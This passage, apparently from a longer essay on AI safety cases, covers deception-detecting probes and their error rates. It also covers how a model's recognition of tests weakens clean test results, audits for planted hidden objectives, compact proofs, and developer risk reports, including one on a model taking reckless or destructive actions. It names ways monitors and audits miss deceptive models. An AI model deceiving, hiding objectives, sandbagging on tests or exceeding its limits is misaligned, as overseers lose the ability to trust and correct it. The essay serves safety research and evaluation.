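Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of misleading answers and flags only 1% of honest ones. This claim also requires the second grade of adequacy, but of the monitor. The monitor has to achieve those rates on the conversations it will be used on, whether or not it reads the mechanism that produces the deception.

A monitor can even work without access to that mechanism. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes that detect deception by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers ran records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's activations. The probe for falsification scored 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It had no access to Gemini's internal process, so GLM-4.7-Flash presumably represents something about the text that reveals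 the falsification.

This score is less impressive at a fixed threshold. The probe caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The overall scores are similar, but the share of deception caught at 1% differs by a factor of about five. A safety case should therefore report error rates at the threshold the monitor will use.

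A safety case also needs an estimate of how common the misconduct is. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 95 deceptive conversations and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 100 is correct. That rate may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a quick second check, but not if each one takes an hour of an expert's time.

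Rates measured on one kind of deception may not apply to another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using the best single probe for every kind of deception improved on the baseline by 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each kind was chosen after seeing the results. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match.

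Some probes fail more systematically. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is true, and cites a score of 0.374 for one kind of deception, which is worse than guessing. When researchers train such a probe only on cases where the model is expected to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the probe may learn to recognise what the task calls for rather than what is true. If the task then calls for a lie, the probe will tend to rate the lie as true.

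Knowing what the probe reads would explain this failure, but testing the probe on deceptive tasks would also reveal the failure. The empiricist's standard is enough for a claim about a detector as long as researchers can collect realistic examples. Realistic examples of deception are difficult to collect because most examples are staged, and a model that deceives people on its own initiative may look different to the monitor.

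### No failures in 3,000 tests

The claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to support. An objective is hidden if the model pursues it when it gets the chance and conceals it otherwise. Even an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on one circuit is not enough, because the objective might involve other parts of the network. The developer needs either to be right about the model's behaviour on every relevant input, including very rare ones, or to understand enough of the network to rule out such an objective in the rest.

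Testing alone gives a limited guarantee. If a model fails a proportion *p* of the time, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

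The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 scenarios provide much less evidence than 3,000 different scenarios. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the tests cannot detect a model that writes insecure code only when the year is given as 2024.

A model that recognises tests undermines the calculation even if the scenarios are varied. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence about how it behaves in real use.

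| Share of the 3,000 tests that the model recognises | Tests that count | 95% upper limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | about 1% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The developer doesn't know which row applies. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without saying so. Interpretability methods could help by estimating how often the model recognises tests, or by suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic tried to do when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The statistical argument would then depend on the interpretability result being right.

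### Fragile assurance

According to Seth and Sankarapu, the central difficulty is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, and argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence that models lack certain properties, such as hidden objectives, while outside evaluators mostly have access only to the models' behaviour.

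They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence is not of the right kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They think claims about hidden objectives and deception need internal evidence, but that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide it on its own.

They propose a trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

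- A probe predicts when the behaviour will occur, with a score of at least 0.95.
- An ablation identifies parts that the behaviour depends on and has a large effect, at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the direction or circuit emerged during that training.

An independent verifier repeats the analyses on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, and publishes the result whether or not it supports the developer's claim.

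Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this would merely replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile mechanistic evidence. They reply that three kinds of evidence that agree are better than one. This is reasonable, but their threshold for probes looks too lenient, because the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* would pass it despite missing four in five cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Circuits are also an unreliable basis for regulation when two analysts derive different statements from them as often as Mahale found.

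The trial would also test an easier kind of claim than the one that motivates it. Reliable refusal is a behavior, so a verifier can check for it on new prompts. Finding the parts of the model responsible for refusal would not show that it has no hidden objective elsewhere.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives without internal evidence. Experiments with planted objectives give some idea of how close evaluators are to doing this.

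### Looking for a planted objective

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, several teams searched a language model for a planted goal. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most teams found it. A team using a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well.

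The game shows that people can find a hidden objective when there is one. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the tools weren't the only difference between the teams. Seth and Sankarapu say the team that did worse was denied access to data. The game also involved only a few teams and one model, so it can't show how often such an investigation would succeed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide better estimates in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

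With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool doesn't use activations. Instead, an auxiliary model writes many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

Success also depended on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it or with example conversations. Among the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, access to internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference for models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, could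 not separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

These numbers show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

Even this is optimistic, because the investigator must always make ten guesses and so can't report finding nothing. Someone would have to check the guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't measure how convincing the wrong ones would look.

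Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of "model organisms", models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it. The more often a model stated its planted bias, the more often auditors without tools for inspecting its internals found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A safety case most needs to rule out models that would not disclose their objectives.

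Judging by these experiments, auditors don't yet routinely catch hidden behaviours from outside the model, and current internal tools don't reliably fix this. In *AuditBench*, the best external tools did better than the internal ones.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can avoid some of the problems with sampling, because it covers every input in a stated set. Compact proofs use an explanation to do this. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copying the number that gets the most.

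The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The other proofs use an explanation of the network to check fewer cases, and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Computation needed (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

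The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but guarantees somewhat less. The third takes even less computation but guarantees far less, because the explanation is not entirely faithful to the network. Gross and colleagues found evidence that more faithful explanations give better guarantees for proofs of a given length.

The proof's guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it is usually weaker. A realist can see a stronger guarantee as a reward for finding the real mechanism, and an empiricist can use the guarantee without believing in the mechanism.

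Small unexplained effects mostly cancel out in ordinary tests, but a proof has to count them all as pushing in the harmful direction unless someone can show otherwise. These worst-case effects add up, so the guarantee soon becomes useless for larger networks. For this small network, checking 3,000 random inputs without finding a mistake would give a much tighter upper limit on the error rate than the second proof, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

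Later work extends proofs to larger models by narrowing the claim. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) starts with a model the size of GPT-2 small, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and adjusts the rest of the model around them. It then verifies a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if any of the final activations change by up to 0.01. The proof applies only to the rebuilt model and these prompts, and Somani reports a prompt outside the list on which the claim fails.

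*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about attention on one input holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. The bounds it can prove become looser as models grow.

Another approach also reasons from the weights but gives up certainty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates roughly how each layer changes it. The method tracks averages, variances and more detailed statistics without running the network on any input. In networks with four hidden layers, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

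The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. A safety case needs this because a sample of 3,000 will probably miss a one-in-a-million event. So far, the method has worked on networks with random weights and simple random inputs. A trained language model has far more structure, and nobody can write down the distribution of everything its users will type.

All of these methods require a precise definition of failure. Failure is easy to define when it means that the output is not the largest number, but not when it means that the model is pursuing a hidden objective. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose networks, given long-standing concerns about how practical these methods are even for modest software.

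### One layer among several

Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide a guarantee against deception. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said researchers once hoped to argue that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception". Networks have turned out to be too messy for that argument. Nanda doesn't expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, and compares such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you.

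Nanda would combine several imperfect methods. Interpretability might reveal that a model recognises when it is being tested, monitor the model cheaply in use, or help investigators understand an incident. Cost matters a great deal for monitoring, because an expensive monitor could double Google's bill for running Gemini, but probes are cheap enough to run on every conversation.

Combining the methods gives more protection when they fail on different cases. If three checks each miss 40% of deceptive models, and their mistakes are independent, only 6.4% of those models get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the checks all miss the same models, 40% still get through.

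Researchers can measure this overlap on planted objectives, but they need a reason to expect the same overlap on real ones. Knowing why each check works would help. For example, a probe and a human reader might both rely on evasive phrasing and so miss the same lies. The knowledge of mechanisms that realists seek is therefore useful even to someone who, like Nanda, has given up on a complete account of the network.

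### What developers do with internal evidence

Anthropic's reports from 2025 and 2026 show how a developer combines such evidence. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models sabotaging people's work. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to additional evidence. Both agreed with the overall risk assessment but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. They could accept the conclusion despite these doubts because some parts of a safety case can support it well enough even when others are weak.

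Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, starts with what one would expect of the model given earlier models and training incentives. It then presents an assessment of the model's alignment, and argues separately that the model could not have undermined that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from the same month, also puts prior expectations before the alignment assessment.

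Evidence from a model's internals helps support the claim that the tests are informative. In a passage quoted by the financial news site Upstox, Anthropic said it did not think Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested was keeping the company from learning about important problems. It cited better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model could do some reasoning that it did not write out.

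Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview had separate sections on measuring the model's unstated awareness of being tested and on inhibiting its internal representations of that awareness. The statistical argument from clean tests requires an estimate of this awareness, but the estimate is only as good as the researchers' account of what those representations are.

Interpretability has also supported claims that something is present. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Such a finding can be useful even if researchers understand only a small part of the network, because they don't have to rule anything out in the rest of it.

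In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Internal evidence had supported its earlier assessments, but Anthropic still had to revise them when models behaved unexpectedly.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Engineers judge an aeroplane's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its performance in tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep updating the case until they retire the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview does some of this, with sections on training environments and on monitoring the training data.

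Evidence about training can lower the probability of a hidden objective before the audit begins, which a better audit can't do. If careful training reduced that initial probability from 10% to 1%, the same clean audit would bring it down to about 0.4% instead of 4.5%. But the 1% estimate would need evidence, and researchers know little about how often training produces hidden objectives.

### What the decision-maker has to understand

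A safety case can contain a good explanation that the decision-maker does not understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think this is becoming more likely as developers work faster and use AI to write their documents (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). They want each safety case to come with a justification of why people understand enough to make the decision.

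Their approach allows parts of an explanation to be literally untrue. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that aids understanding because it leaves out detail. The safety case has to identify these simplifications and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. For example, it may be harmless to ignore a signal that contributes 0.1 to a network's total, but only while the signal stays that small.

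The decision-maker also keeps a list of things they do not fully understand, recording how well they understand each one and whether the decision depends on that understanding. A manager may not know how a test works internally, but this doesn't matter if the decision depends only on the result. If the decision also depends on how the test works, the manager has to learn more, justify relying on someone who understands it, or withhold the decision.

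A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the underlying model could not cause severe harm by scheming, but it covered use within Google and concerned harms far larger than the company's $10 million limit. The team could not fix the problems it found, so it changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in better controls. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested whether their exercises for decision-makers measure real understanding.

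We can use the list to decide when a deception monitor needs a true explanation. If the monitor only selects conversations for people to review, and the developer has measured its error rates on similar conversations, nobody needs to know what its direction represents. If the developer instead treats the lack of an alert in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that the model is honest, the decision depends on what the direction represents and whether the model could deceive without it. The manager may currently have nobody to defer to on either point.
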